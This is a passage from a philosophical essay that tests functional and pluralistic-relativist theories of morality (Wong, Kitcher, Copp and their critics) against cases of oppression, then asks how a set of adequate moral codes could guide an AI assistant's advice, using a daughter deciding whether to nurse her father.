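Wong's own argument for plurality in *Natural Moralities* starts from an experience he calls moral ambivalence. As Gowans describes it in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a person is ambivalent when she disagrees with someone about a serious moral question, sees that the other view is reasonable, and becomes less confident that her own is uniquely right. Wong felt something like this when half of him agreed with his mother about happiness and duty.

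Wong explains the experience by saying that both sides usually accept the same values but rank them differently. The shared values help each side see the other as reasonable. If he is right, there are several basic moral values, and none reduces to the others. He thinks pluralistic relativism best explains this, given what we know about human beings from psychology, anthropology and evolutionary biology. On this view, human nature and the function of morality limit what an adequate code can contain, which explains why people share so many values. But the limits are broad, which explains why people rank those values differently. Universalists typically respond to ambivalence by denying that there are several basic values, and Wong finds this implausible.

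Wong does not claim that disagreement alone proves relativism. People often disagree about questions that have one right answer, because they lack evidence, interpret it differently or want to agree with their friends. They may also be protecting their self-esteem. Someone successful may believe she did it all herself, because she remembers the obstacles better than the help. Universalists use errors like these to explain moral disagreement, and Wong accepts that they explain some of it.

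Wong thinks that to find out whether they explain the rest, we have to study the other side's values. Suppose two friends split a restaurant bill and calculate different tips in their heads. Each knows that the other has seen the same bill and is about as good at arithmetic, so each has some reason to doubt her own answer. In a moral dispute, neither side can tell whether the other is equally well placed to judge until it understands the values behind the other's position. Wong has spent much of his career studying Confucian ethics in this way. He told Marshall that he does not think the best versions of it, or of some Western ethics, are in error, but that he was "not sure at all" that he had fully understood the matter.

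Gowans doubts that moral ambivalence is widespread. Many people will admit that their opponents are reasonable in some respects, but he thinks few of them see this as a reason to doubt their own view. Wong could answer that more people ought to feel ambivalent. Gowans replies that Wong would have to defend this claim with much the same considerations he already uses to support pluralistic relativism. Ambivalence would then result from accepting the theory, so it would not be independent evidence for it. Even people who do feel ambivalent have other moral experiences, which a different theory might explain better.

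Wong now also appeals to research on whether ordinary people think morality is objective. That research is relevant to relativism, but it would not directly answer Gowans, because someone can doubt that morality is objective without feeling torn about any particular question.

Gowans does not think this damages Wong's central argument, which relies on facts about human beings rather than ambivalence. If those facts leave enough undecided, more than one code passes the functional test, even if everybody is certain that their own is best. Ambivalence could also have a simpler explanation. The eldest child may feel torn because a single moral code permits either choice, and universalists can accept a code like that.

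### One morality in different circumstances

Universalists can go further and try to explain moral variety in general without relativism. Gowans points out that a single general principle can require an act in one situation, require the opposite in another and permit either in a third. For example, the principle that adult children must make sure their parents are cared for might require the eldest child to stay in a country without pensions or nursing homes, but permit the child to leave in a country with good public care. The two customs would be very different, but both would follow from the same morality.

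Wong's main answer is that circumstances do not explain all the differences. Some come from local criteria, which he calls "expressions of the contingent value priorities that differentiate one morality from another". Two families could have the same income, equally healthy parents and the same nursing home nearby, and still disagree about whether the child should go. More information about their circumstances would not end the disagreement, because they disagree about whether duty to parents matters more than independence.

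A determined universalist could treat those priorities as one more circumstance. The single true morality would then include a principle such as "Live by your own community's priorities, provided that its code is adequate." This extends the reply Gowans describes and makes the universalist much harder to refute. Wong and the universalist now give each family the same advice, so it is unclear whether they still disagree about anything.

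They do disagree in at least one kind of case, though this is an inference from Wong's account of moral truth. One of Gowans's Confucian families in the United States might live next door to a family that values independence more. Each has an eldest son with a job offer overseas, and the households are alike in every other relevant way. The neighbours' son leaves with his parents' blessing. The Confucian mother says, "He was wrong to leave," but his parents say, "He did nothing wrong."

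A universalist who ignores the families' priorities has to apply one rule to both sons. If that rule lets them leave, the mother is wrong about the neighbours' son, and would also be wrong to say that her own son must stay. A universalist who treats priorities as circumstances can say that her son must stay and the neighbours' son may go, which makes her right about her own son but still wrong about the neighbours'.

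In *Natural Moralities*, however, Wong lets a group's adequate norms determine what is true for its members. If Confucian norms tell all eldest sons to stay, including those who aren't Confucian, then the mother's statement is true when she makes it. The other parents' statement is also true when they make it. No universalist can accept that both statements are true, since they are about the same son and the same departure.

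Wong could avoid this result by saying that an adequate Confucian code applies only to people who live by it. He would then reach the same verdict as the second universalist. The practical difference is small in any case. Wong thinks every adequate code values accommodation, so the mother should stay on good terms with her neighbours whatever she thinks of their son.

The functional argument does not depend on how this dispute is resolved. A universalist who tells each family to live by its own priorities accepts that the function of morality is not enough to decide between their codes, and denies only that there is more than one true morality. The argument's opponent is a universalist who thinks everyone in the same circumstances should rank family and independence the same way. To defend that view, she needs either a reason for the ranking that does not come from the function of morality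 or a stricter account of what that function requires.

### The code that serves a society best

In *Is Society-Centered Moral Theory a Contemporary Version of Natural Law Theory?*, David Copp offers a stricter account. He starts from much the same idea as Wong, that the point of morality is to let the members of a society get along, cope with shared difficulties and meet their needs. But for Copp, roughly, a code is justified for a society if the society would meet its needs better by living under that code than under any other. Theft is wrong in a society if the code justified for it prohibits theft.

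In 1995 Copp put this in terms of the code that a society would be rational to choose. He now prefers to leave choice out, because the earlier version relied on a theory of rational choice that needed its own defence. On either version, a code can be justified even if nobody chose it and the society's members dislike it. Copp imagines a society whose members firmly reject birth control, although a code that permits it would serve their needs better. He holds that their rejection would not make birth control wrong. On Wong's view, their existing code's ban on birth control could be correct for them if that code is adequate, even though another code would serve them somewhat better.

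Copp's theory is still a form of relativism. He says that wrongness is always relative to a society, as weight is relative to a gravitational field. An act that is wrong under one society's justified code may not be wrong under another's. For example, a desert society may need strict rules about sharing wells that a society in a rainy valley can do without.

Copp's theory still allows much less variety than Wong's, because Copp thinks that all societies have the same needs. Gampel's review of Copp's essay collection *Morality in a Natural World* gives physical integrity, social harmony and peaceful relations with neighbours as examples. When Copp judges which code is justified for a society, he also disregards the moral values its members already hold, and he thinks that societies generally have no other kinds of values. He concludes that it would generally be rational for societies in similar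 circumstances to make similar choices. Suppose two such societies differ only in that one puts harmony first and the other puts individual rights first. Wong can accept both codes, but Copp's theory implies that at least one society probably has its priorities wrong.

Some rules might be justified in every society. Copp (1997), in *Does Moral Theory Need the Concept of Society?*, argues that his relativism allows certain acts to be wrong without qualification. Copp (1998), in *Morality and Society*, adds that this relativism is compatible with "moral universals". He treats their existence as an empirical question, since a rule is universal only if it serves the needs of every society. A rule against torture is a likely example, because he thinks it plausible that a society's ability to thrive depends partly on torture being rare.

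But several codes can still tie for best. If each of the two farmers needs four sacks of grain and has no use for more, splits of four and six, five and five, and six and four all meet their needs equally well. Copp mentions in a note that several codes might be equally rational for a society to choose, but sets the possibility aside to keep his summary simple.

Another difficulty is that a society's needs can conflict. One code might unite people at home by making them suspicious of foreigners, while another might improve relations abroad but cause more quarrels at home. Gampel supposes that Copp has in mind some quantitative measure of which code best meets a society's needs. Such a measure would have to give definite weights to harmony at home and peace abroad, and it is hard to see where those weights would come from. This is an inference from Copp's theory, but Kitcher found the same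 problem in conflicts between the functions of ethics. Copp cannot let each society set the weights by its own moral values, as Wong would, because he has excluded those values from the test. He would have to show that facts about how societies survive determine the weights, and those facts may not be precise enough to select a single code.

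## Whether the test rules out oppression

A slave plantation could run in good order for decades. The enslaved people brought in the crop, most of them never openly rebelled, and the owners helped one another and settled their quarrels. If the function of morality is just to let people live and work together, the slaveholders' code seems to have served it. A defender of the functional test may answer that this was not real cooperation, because that requires taking everyone's wishes into account. Slavery then fails the test, but only because the defender has included everyone's wishes in the function of morality, which the slaveholders would never have accepted.

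Anyone who judges moral codes by their function faces a dilemma. If we describe the function without moral terms, stable oppression may pass the test. If we describe it so that oppression cannot pass, we have added a moral premise that we must defend with some other argument. Kitcher tries to avoid the dilemma by appealing to the problem that ethics first solved, and Wong by requiring that a code's justification not depend on falsehoods.

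### Order kept by fear

A king who ignores his subjects' wishes can keep them quiet by punishing anyone who makes trouble. Kitcher does not count this as ethical progress, or even as part of the ethical project. He says the king treats only the symptoms of altruism failures, such as fights and tension, and leaves the failures as they were.

Buchanan (2012), in *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical*, asks why that should matter. If people first made rules to escape the costs of altruism failures, a king who ends the fighting has done what the rules were for. This case underlies his objection that Kitcher gives ethics two functions, avoiding the costs and remedying the failures. He thinks each function creates a difficulty for Kitcher.

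The wish to avoid trouble is not a moral motive, so a history that starts from it can explain how morality grew out of something non-moral. But Kitcher has to explain why people would go on remedying altruism failures after some of them had found easier ways to avoid trouble. A wish to take account of everybody for its own sake would explain that, but it looks very much like a moral commitment, so a history that starts from it assumes some of the morality it is supposed to explain.

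### When everyone could refuse

According to Buchanan, Kitcher overlooks the difference because it did not exist in the early bands, whose members all needed one another. Each adult could credibly threaten to stop cooperating, so each had something like a veto. Buchanan calls this equality of threat advantage.

Buchanan doubts that early bands were so equal. A clumsy hunter probably needed the band more than it needed him, especially if other bands were far away and might not take him in. An outstanding hunter or a ferocious fighter could demand more than the rest. In some small-scale societies that anthropologists have studied, men also control women's sexual lives and access to food.

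Kitcher is not persuaded by the sources on women's inequality, which he calls controversial, particularly as evidence about our ancestors. He relies on other anthropologists, including Bruce Knauft and Christopher Boehm, and on Marjorie Shostak's account of the lives of !Kung women. He also argues that bands of about 80 people had to stay united because rival bands preyed on them. On his account, inequality grew only in roughly the last ten thousand years, after people had domesticated animals and societies had become larger.

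Some of Kitcher's critics agree that foragers were broadly equal but explain it differently. Sterelny (2012), in *Morality's Dark Past*, points out that foragers are highly skilled and often armed, which makes them hard to force to work. They have little property to pass on to their children, and they can walk away from anyone who tries to rule them, whereas farmers are tied to their fields. Foragers also had rules against domination, but those rules did not stop hierarchies from forming once people took up farming. Sterelny concludes that foragers' equality may have depended more on their way of life than on their rules.

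If so, the example of the early bands supports Kitcher's argument less than he needs. People attended to one another's wishes when everyone could refuse, and in many places they stopped once some people no longer could. We would expect this if the function of moral rules had always been to avoid trouble.

### Causes and symptoms

Kitcher replies that Buchanan has misunderstood what an altruism failure is. Kitcher means any failure to respond to someone, not the lack of one particular kind of altruism. He compares the underlying problem, that human altruism is so limited, to a parasitic infection, and he thinks people have to treat that cause.

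The comparison suits a small band better than a kingdom. Unrest in a kingdom has at least two causes: the king ignores his subjects' wishes, and the subjects are able to resist. The king can end the unrest by removing either cause. Kitcher regards the king's indifference as a disease but would not regard the subjects' ability to resist as one. Most of us would agree, but we agree because we already think the subjects' wishes matter.

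Kitcher's reply also suggests a better answer, though he does not develop it this way. He compares the pain of the disease to the frustration people feel when others ignore what they want. A subject who is too frightened to complain still feels that frustration, so the king has silenced people without curing even their symptoms. This answer does not assume that everyone's wishes have equal weight, and it explains why rule by fear fails even when it lasts for centuries.

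But it does assume that the subjects' frustration is part of the problem morality exists to solve, even when it causes no trouble for anyone else. In a band where anyone could refuse to help, one person's frustration soon became everyone's problem, but this need not happen in a kingdom, so the assumption needs a different defense there. The test also excludes fairly little, since even a lord who gives his serfs Sundays off has responded to their wishes to some extent. Buchanan notes that countless possible norms acknowledge everybody's wishes, and that some of them are extremely unequal.

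Buchanan suggests two ways to fill the gap. People may have learned to reason about their norms until they saw that each person matters, regardless of what threats that person can make. Or societies that took everyone's wishes seriously may have outcompeted those that did not. The competitive explanation would help Kitcher more because it needs no moral premise, but someone would have to show that it is true. Some slaveholding societies did not collapse quickly, and some conquered their neighbours.

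### Rules in the hands of rulers

Sterelny goes further than Buchanan in thinking that, since farming began and complex societies developed, people have used moral rules more to exploit and oppress others than to keep a fair peace. He thinks the best parts of social life come from sympathy and from the trust people build by working together. When he and his partner walk up a hill, for example, each wants to go partly because the other does. He isn't doing her a favour, and neither of them is obeying a rule.

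Kitcher treats chimpanzee punishment as a crude forerunner of moral rules, but Sterelny reads it differently. The strongest males do most of the punishing, and they often punish whoever started a fight. But a chimpanzee may start a fight because another has treated it badly, so a dominant male who stops the fight may be protecting the one who caused the grievance. Sterelny calls this "the peace of the victors". The same can happen under a human code that forbids people to disturb the peace regardless of what upset them.

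He concludes that if people have mostly used moral rules to dominate one another, the history of ethics should lower our confidence in those rules. Kitcher could reply that we can use them better from now on, but then his defence of ethics would depend on his hopes for its future rather than on its history.

Kitcher replies that he never thought the whole history was worth celebrating. He had already written that moral training can warp people, and that belief in a divine lawgiver solved some problems and created many others. He also thinks early rules and sympathy strengthened each other, since people who had settled a few quarrels cooperated more and came to care more about one another. Sterelny admits that his own account is a gross oversimplification, and Kitcher thinks they probably disagree only about how much weight to give each cause.

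That is a reasonable way to settle the historical dispute, but it does not resolve the dilemma. Kitcher calls the later hierarchies distortions of the ethical project. He could equally well have said that the project adapted to new conditions, as transport did when people invented cars. To call the change a distortion, he has to treat the early, equal period as the standard for judging what came later. Kitcher presents that period as an ideal we can still use, but Baurmann (2012), in *The Golden Age of the Campfire*, doubts his account of it. Even if the account is accurate, coming first does not make equality the standard.

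### Equal as far as cooperation requires

Smith asks which moral statements would be true if Kitcher consistently held to a non-moral function. He thinks Kitcher should then say that ethics remedies only those altruism failures that would interfere with cooperation. On Kitcher's definition of moral truth, it would be false that women are the equals of men. At most, Kitcher could truly say that men ought to treat women as equals wherever women would otherwise stop cooperating.

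Suppose the women of a village will stop working with the men unless they can own land, but will put up with lower wages. On this account, the men ought to let them own land, and the lower wages are not unjust. Smith doesn't give this example, but the conclusion follows from his argument. An unequal arrangement can be stable, as in the game of dividing ten sacks of grain.

Smith tells a cynical story about how this could happen. Men have more power than women and would like to keep all their privileges, but they need women's cooperation, so they have to compromise. How much they concede depends on how much power each side has. Suppose everyone comes to believe that women simply are men's equals. Women may then campaign less, because they trust men to make the remaining changes willingly, and men give up less than they otherwise would have. The belief in equality helps keep the unequal arrangement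 stable, although the belief is false by Kitcher's definition. Smith says the story is interesting only because it seems more or less accurate.

The test protects animals even less. Kitcher argues that when people domesticated animals they created something like a society with nonhuman members, and that causing or ignoring unnecessary pain makes human lives less good. Smith finds this credible as ethical reasoning but thinks Kitcher's own account doesn't support it. People already ignore vast amounts of animal pain and still cooperate with one another as well as ever. If cooperation is the standard, relieving pain is good only where ignoring it would hinder cooperation. A dairy farmer would have to spare her cows only the pain that lowered their yield or upset her neighbours.

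Kitcher would reject Smith's version of the function, because he thinks failures to respond to others are themselves the problem. This reply protects his claims about women, but only by relying again on the description that Buchanan suspects contains a moral premise. It helps less with animals, because Kitcher's original problem arose among people in one band, who needed one another. Someone still has to argue that cows belong among those whose wishes count.

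Amia Srinivasan, reviewing Kitcher's book in the London Review of Books, sees an earlier problem in the kind of question he is answering. We can explain why Sarah believes in keeping promises by describing how promising evolved, or by giving reasons she might offer herself, such as that a promise creates a special duty to the person who received it. Only the reasons justify her belief. Kitcher says that people came to accept women's rights after learning that many women wanted a public life and could have one without ruining family life. Srinivasan allows that this may be how feminism began, but says that the equality of men and women justifies feminism, and would hold even if accepting women's rights had caused a good deal of trouble.

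She also worries that if the history had gone differently, "evil might turn out to be good" under Kitcher's theory. A regime in which everyone defers to a leader, for example, may be very good at easing social tension. She does not fault the theory for failing to prevent such a regime, since no theory of ethics could. Kitcher defines progress by more than calm, so this is too quick as an objection to his whole view, but it does apply to any functional test that measures only how smoothly people live together.

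Srinivasan still concludes that we should take Kitcher's view seriously because it makes people answerable to one another instead of to priests or abstract principles, and she finds that ethically attractive in its own right. Kitcher could accept this defence, but it is a moral argument and does not follow from the function of ethics.

### Creatures too weak to resist

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined rational creatures who live among us but are so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment, however badly we treated them. Hume thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would not owe them justice and they could not have any rights or property. He thought justice exists because it is useful to rough equals who have to deal with one another, and it would not be useful to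 us in that way with these creatures.

Hume said that this relation plainly exists between humans and animals. He also said that Europeans' much greater power had tempted them to think they stood in the same relation to Native Americans, and to drop all restraints of justice and even of humanity. He thought women were in a different position because, although men together were strong enough to enslave them, women could usually win over enough men to share in society's rights.

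In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart listed some facts about human beings that explain why every lasting society has rules against violence and theft. One of them is approximate equality. People differ in strength and intelligence, but nobody is strong enough to dominate the rest alone for long, because even the strongest person has to sleep. So everyone has something to gain from a system in which people leave one another alone.

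Hart saw that this explanation is limited, because although one person cannot dominate everybody else, an organised, disciplined and well-armed group can dominate another group that cannot organise. He concluded that a society must protect some of its members with its rules if it is to survive, but need not protect all of them. In slave societies, for example, the masters restrained themselves toward one another, while the enslaved had reason only to fear the system.

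These examples show why people with nothing to bargain with are the hard case for a functional test. In the repeated harvest game, each farmer helped because the other could stop helping. If one grows too old to work, he has no help to withdraw, so the other loses his reason to bring in the old farmer's crop. Norms of gratitude may protect him because he helped in the past, but they don't protect a child born with a severe disability who may never help anyone. A code can leave such people unprotected without any loss of cooperation, as long as nobody with more power objects.

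Buchanan uses the name "morality as self-interested reciprocity" for the view that people have moral standing only if they can help or harm others. He finds versions of it in Epicurus, Hobbes and, most systematically, the contemporary philosopher David Gauthier. The idea of human rights conflicts with this view, because people have those rights simply as human beings. Buchanan thinks many of us regard the idea of human rights as one of the greatest advances in morality, and that Kitcher cannot explain it. He notes that the Nazis carried the opposite idea to its conclusion when they called some people "useless eaters".

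Kitcher wants the rich to respond to the world's poorest people, and he argues that we now affect one another across the whole planet, as the members of a band once did. But Buchanan observes that the richest people have been very good at protecting themselves from the harmful effects of global inequality. They can harm the poor far more easily than the poor can harm them, so the comparison with a band fails for relations between rich and poor, where Kitcher most needs it to hold.

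### Subordination without lies

Wong's test is whether a code can be justified to the people it governs. This excludes any code that, like O'Connor's, needs falsehoods to justify putting some people below others. The test does not depend on everyone having the power to refuse.

In practice, requiring that a code not depend on false beliefs rules out many codes. Oppressors usually say that God or nature intended them to be in charge, or that the people below them are happier that way, and these claims are often false. Cooperation alone would not require true beliefs. Buchanan points out that by a purely functional standard, a false belief may do better than a true one. For example, a village that believes an invisible god punishes thieves may lose less grain than a village of sceptics.

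Oppression doesn't always depend on lies. A conqueror might truthfully tell the people of a town that his soldiers will kill them unless they work for him. Wong can still exclude the conqueror's rule, because on his account the function of morality is to promote cooperation without force, and the townspeople are obeying a threat rather than following a moral code.

In a valley where one family owns all the fields, a landowner can offer the landless food in exchange for a life of service without threatening anybody or making any claim about their nature. They accept because the alternative is hunger. Whether they accept voluntarily depends on what counts as coercion. If only threats of violence count, the arrangement passes the test. If taking advantage of someone's lack of alternatives also counts, the arrangement fails, but then we need a view about who was entitled to the fields in the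 first place. That is a moral question, and under the valley's own code the landowner was entitled to them.

Oppression can also make its own justification true. If a society does not teach girls to read, husbands can truthfully say that their wives cannot read a contract. Wong's test excludes the claim that women are incapable by nature, but the husbands need only the fact that their wives cannot read. A stricter test could require the justification to include every relevant truth, such as that the wives would have learned if someone had taught them. This would rule out the husbands' excuse, but they could still answer that they prefer a society in which women do not read.

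That answer states a priority, and priorities are the hardest case for Wong because his theory leaves them to each group. An example would be a clan whose eldest man decides where everyone lives and whom they marry. His reason is that a family needs one head and matters more than what any one member wants, not that the others are stupid. In the quarrel over the opened letters, the mother ranked family above privacy, and no fact could refute that priority. The clan's ranking is the same kind of priority, but its members have to give up much more.

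Another of Wong's constraints is that an adequate code must help people become effective agents. This counted against elders who decide everything for their adult children, so the clan's code looks inadequate too. It also counts against slavery, even when nobody lies about the slaves, so it is probably Wong's best protection against oppression that doesn't rely on deception.

Requiring a code to support effective agency rules out oppression only if the requirement covers everyone who lives under the code. A plantation's owners and overseers must be capable, but the owners may prefer field workers who cannot plan an escape. Gowans, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reports that Wong thinks an adequate morality gives human beings on the whole a basis for flourishing, but not necessarily each individual. Wong adds this qualification to allow that some people may flourish without caring about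 morality, not to excuse neglecting them. But if "on the whole" were also the standard for adequacy, a code could pass while sacrificing a minority. Gowans also reports that Wong hopes for a "communitarian commitment to strong equality", but this hope does not make equality a universal constraint.

Wong's reason for banning deception also depends on a historical claim, that morality developed as a largely voluntary way of getting people to cooperate. Cofnas (2020) argues in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs* that moral norms began with force. Drawing on Boehm, whom Kitcher also cites, he says that in early bands a majority united and imposed rules on everyone for the common good. He thinks a society's prevailing norms depend largely on the balance of power between its factions. In his view, people can impose almost any norms, but those that frustrate many people's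 deepest impulses are less stable because people resist them.

Wong could reply that the majority who made those rules supported them willingly and mostly used force against bullies. But the rules governed the bullies too, whether or not they agreed. If Cofnas is right, moral codes have always combined willing cooperation with force, and Wong cannot learn from their history alone that the willing cooperation is what makes them moral. He may still prefer codes that people accept freely and with full knowledge. That preference is attractive, but in holding it he already grants the people at the bottom a claim to be told the truth.

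### Whose problems count

The philosopher Rahel Jaeggi has tried to judge social change without assuming any particular outcome. In *Progress and Regression*, she treats progress as a process of solving problems and learning from experience, and regression as a failure to learn. Different societies have different problems, so progress can take many forms. She hopes this approach will let her condemn slavery and Nazism without holding up Western societies as the model for everyone else.

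Fuerstein (2025), in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, doubts that she can do both. The oppressed have problems, but so do their oppressors, who may regard the demands of the oppressed as the main one. Saying that only one side is learning doesn't help, because supporters of right-wing parties in the United States and Germany also say experience has taught them that mass immigration was a mistake. Fuerstein thinks they are wrong, but he admits that his explanation would rely on factual and moral views he already holds.

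Jaeggi says that such movements deny reality, for example by insisting that traditional roles for men and women are natural. Fuerstein replies that someone can accept that these roles are social conventions and still think it better to live by them. The husbands who say they prefer a society in which women do not read take this position. They have the facts right but disagree about what kind of society to want.

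Fuerstein prefers an approach derived from John Dewey, the pragmatist who also influenced Kitcher. It holds that a society makes progress when its members become more satisfied with their way of life after careful thought, with good information and sympathy for one another. White nationalists are frustrated too, but Fuerstein expects that people discussing their extreme proposals as equals under these conditions would reject them. His objection to the proposals depends on his openly stated assumption that everyone should take part as an equal, not on the idea of solving problems.

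Someone who makes this assumption has to accept the comparisons between countries that follow from it. Fuerstein compares Sweden with Pakistan, which does much worse on standard measures of women's equality, and says that Sweden is clearly better on the Deweyan view. Of the ten most equal countries on the United Nations' index of gender inequality, only one is outside the West. He calls this a weak form of hegemony, without violence or theft, and he thinks that any theory strong enough to condemn oppression at home will also support unwelcome comparisons with other countries.

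This is a serious problem for Wong, although Fuerstein does not discuss him. Wong wants to exclude oppressive moral codes but keep several adequate ones, including Confucian codes that put relationships before individual rights. If only liberal values could exclude oppression, most of the codes he wants to keep might fail the test along with the slaveholders' code.

Fuerstein says that liberals combine two commitments: everyone's interests have equal weight, and people's own considered judgments about how their lives are going take priority over tradition. A Confucian family could accept that a daughter's interests matter as much as a son's and still deny that she is always the best judge of them. Wong could therefore add the first commitment as a premise without adding the second.

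A modest version, which is an inference and not Wong's proposal, would require a code to do its job for everyone who lives under it, not only for those whose help the others need. O'Connor's code would then fail even if he withdrew every false claim he made about Black people, because it did not serve the people enslaved under it. The disabled child would also count. The code that puts the eldest child's independence first and the code that puts the parents first could both pass. The clan would remain a hard case if its members thought about it and said they were content.

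The function of morality does not establish this premise. Hume's powerful neighbours and Hart's masters could each reject it and still have a working code among themselves. But far more moral traditions can accept it than can accept liberalism, and anyone who adds it openly is no longer hiding a moral assumption in the word "function". The premise covers only persons, so someone who thinks animals' pain matters has to extend it, and will need a reason that has nothing to do with cooperation.

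## How a set of acceptable codes could guide an AI

Suppose an AI developer accepts the functional test, along with the moral premise that a code must fulfill its function for everyone who lives under it. Several codes meet both requirements. When a user asks what she ought to do, the developer's assistant has to give one reply, but the codes may imply different ones. So the developer also needs a rule for choosing an action based on a set of codes.

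Little published work seems to apply Wong's or Kitcher's account to AI, although two proposals come close. The formal set, the worked example and the rules for choosing that follow are therefore inferences from Wong's and Kitcher's views.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, treat norms and institutions as tools people have developed for living together despite deep disagreement. They think the usual question, how to align AI with human values, wrongly assumes a single set of values, and they prefer to ask "How can we live together?" They want AI systems to know more about the situations they act in and to keep learning from people's approval and disapproval. They also want communities to shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society, and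 many overlapping authorities to share control.

They deny that "anything goes", and point to procedural norms and the condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes. But they accept that coercion, self-interest and habit can hold a society together. Wong does not count coerced obedience as cooperation, so he could judge a society's code inadequate even if the society is stable in their sense. An earlier paper from much the same group, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, admits that norms can do harm, with examples including slavery and norms that stop people discussing how unpopular an authoritarian regime is. A designer who starts from the role of norms in keeping the peace still needs a test to exclude some norms.

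In *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, Yaacov (2025) proposes a system with two layers. A universal layer filters out morally indefensible arguments, and a local layer learns how a community weighs the considerations that remain. For example, one country may reward merit at the expense of equality, but no country may use the system to discriminate against a religious minority. The system, which has not been built, would learn its moral threshold from philosophical writing and from cases in which a respectable theory leads to a terrible conclusion, such as killing one patient to give their organs to five others.

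Yaacov rejects relativism because he thinks even its advanced versions cannot condemn oppressive norms across cultures. That objection does not apply to Wong's version, whose universal constraints are meant to allow such condemnation. The function of morality might even help Yaacov explain why a norm falls below his threshold, beyond the fact that philosophers find it indefensible.

### A threshold on every test

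The functional tests might cover reciprocity, justification without falsehoods, accommodation and support for effective agency. Let *f*ᵢ(*c*) be how well a code *c* does on test *i*, and let *t*ᵢ be the lowest acceptable result. The set of adequate codes is then

*A* = { *c* : *f*ᵢ(*c*) ≥ *t*ᵢ for every *i* }.

This doesn't require an exact scale, because people only have to judge whether a code reaches each threshold. A code that misses one threshold cannot make up for it by far exceeding another.

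Suppose people give codes marks out of ten for keeping the peace and for supporting effective agency. A plantation's code gets 9 and 1, and three other codes get 6 and 6, 5 and 7, and 5 and 5. If a code must get at least 5 on each test, the plantation's code fails and the others pass. If a designer tripled the marks for peace and added the two marks together, the plantation's code would score highest, with 28 against 24, 22 and 20.

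Some designers avoid adding up scores by keeping a "Pareto frontier", which leaves out an option only if another is at least as good on every count and better on at least one. The frontier would include the plantation's code, because nothing beats it for peace, and leave out the code with 5 and 5, although that code is adequate. The threshold handles both codes better, because it rejects the plantation's code and accepts the adequate one.

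But a frontier and a set of adequate codes share a problem. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that methods which keep several values separate only postpone comparing them, because a system has to compare them when it acts. The set *A* contains codes, not actions, so someone who knows exactly which codes belong to it may still not know what to tell a user.

### Nursing a father

A forty-year-old woman works in a city far from her father. He has had a stroke and has asked her to move home and nurse him. Good paid care is available near his house, and she and her brother could afford it together. She asks an AI assistant what she ought to do.

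The assistant could advise her to move home, or to keep her job and pay for a carer. It could explain both options and their drawbacks and ask what matters most to her and her family, without recommending either. Or it could tell her that women's purpose is to nurse others, so she has nothing to decide.

Three of the codes the AI might draw on are adequate. One puts family first. The father raised his children, so both of them owe him their own care, not just money. Relatives may be disappointed in a child who refuses, but they may not disown her. The second code puts independence first. Children must make sure a frail parent is looked after, but nobody should press an adult to give up her work. The third is based on need, and since a good carer could meet the father's needs, it allows either choice.

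A fourth code requires daughters, but not sons, to nurse, on the grounds that women are by nature unfit for other work. The code fails on justification because that reason is false, and on effective agency because a society that believes it will not bother to teach girls a trade.

| Code | Advise her to move home | Advise her to pay for a carer | Set out the options | Say nursing is what women are for |
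|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family first | Permits | Forbids | Permits | Forbids |
| Independence first | Forbids | Permits | Permits | Forbids |
| Need first | Permits | Permits | Permits | Forbids |
| Daughters must serve (rejected) | Permits | Forbids | Forbids | Permits |

The rejected code permits advising her to move home, but two adequate codes also permit it. The functional test rules out codes rather than individual replies, so the advice is still acceptable, though not for the reason the rejected code gives.

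### What every code permits, and what any code permits

A cautious developer could let the assistant do only what every adequate code permits. In this case, it would set out the options without giving its own view. That is a decent reply, but it may disappoint a woman who has already listed the options and wants to know what someone else thinks.

The rule also has the odd consequence that a developer who tolerates more codes can leave the assistant with fewer permitted replies. Each further code that passes the test can shorten the list of replies that all the codes permit, but can never lengthen it. If the family-first code also held that anyone who sees a person's duty should tell her so, it would forbid neutrality, and the assistant could not reply at all. Leibo and colleagues similarly complain that designers of current systems, who do not know where a conversation is taking place, choose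 defaults bland enough for the least forgiving setting.

Overton pluralism, a form of "pluralistic alignment", resembles the cautious rule. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* reports that Sorensen and colleagues distinguished it from two other forms in 2024. Under Overton pluralism, an answer covers a range of acceptable views, so that most users can find their own in it. The daughter would hear that many families would expect her to go and that many others would not. But the designer must already know which views are acceptable, and the functional test is one way to decide that.

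The cautious rule makes most sense for actions that nobody can undo. If the assistant managed the father's affairs and could sell his house to pay for a carer, it should probably wait unless every adequate code would allow the sale.

The most permissive rule allows whatever at least one adequate code permits. It leaves the daughter's assistant with three permitted replies and no reason to prefer any of them. A company that sold home care could have its assistant recommend a paid carer to everybody without breaking the rule.

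Replies that are each acceptable alone can also combine to produce an outcome that no adequate code permits. Suppose the assistant follows the family-first code with the daughter and persuades her to move home. It then follows the independence-first code with her brother and tells him he can get on with his life, since their father now has someone to look after him. The daughter is left to do all the work. The family-first code would have required her brother to share it, and the independence-first code would have forbidden pressing her to move.

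Sorensen and colleagues' distributional pluralism has the first of these problems. A distributionally pluralistic model gives varied answers in proportions that match the opinions of a population. If 60 percent of people would tell the daughter to go home, the model would tell her that about 60 percent of the time. This is useful to social scientists who want to simulate a population, but the daughter asked for advice, and the answer she got would depend on chance.

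A developer could assign weights to the codes instead of leaving the choice to chance. Dale and Saad favour a parliamentary approach in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, which studies how evolutionary explanations of moral belief bear on AI. In the parliamentary model that Gabriel describes, a person assigns each moral theory a probability of being true and judges the options on that basis. Gabriel objects that people who assign different probabilities would still disagree. If several codes are true, as Wong's pluralistic relativism holds, the weights cannot be the probabilities that each is the one true code, so the developer needs another basis for them.

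### The code of the people concerned

A third rule is to follow the code of the people whose lives are in question, if that code is adequate. This fits Wong's idea of local criteria, and it can give the daughter a definite answer. If everyone in her family believes that children should nurse their parents, the assistant can say so and help her plan the move. An assistant could follow this rule through steerable pluralism, the remaining form described by Sorensen and colleagues, which lets a user steer the model toward her own outlook. The functional test would prevent a father from using steering to get advice based on a code that requires daughters to serve.

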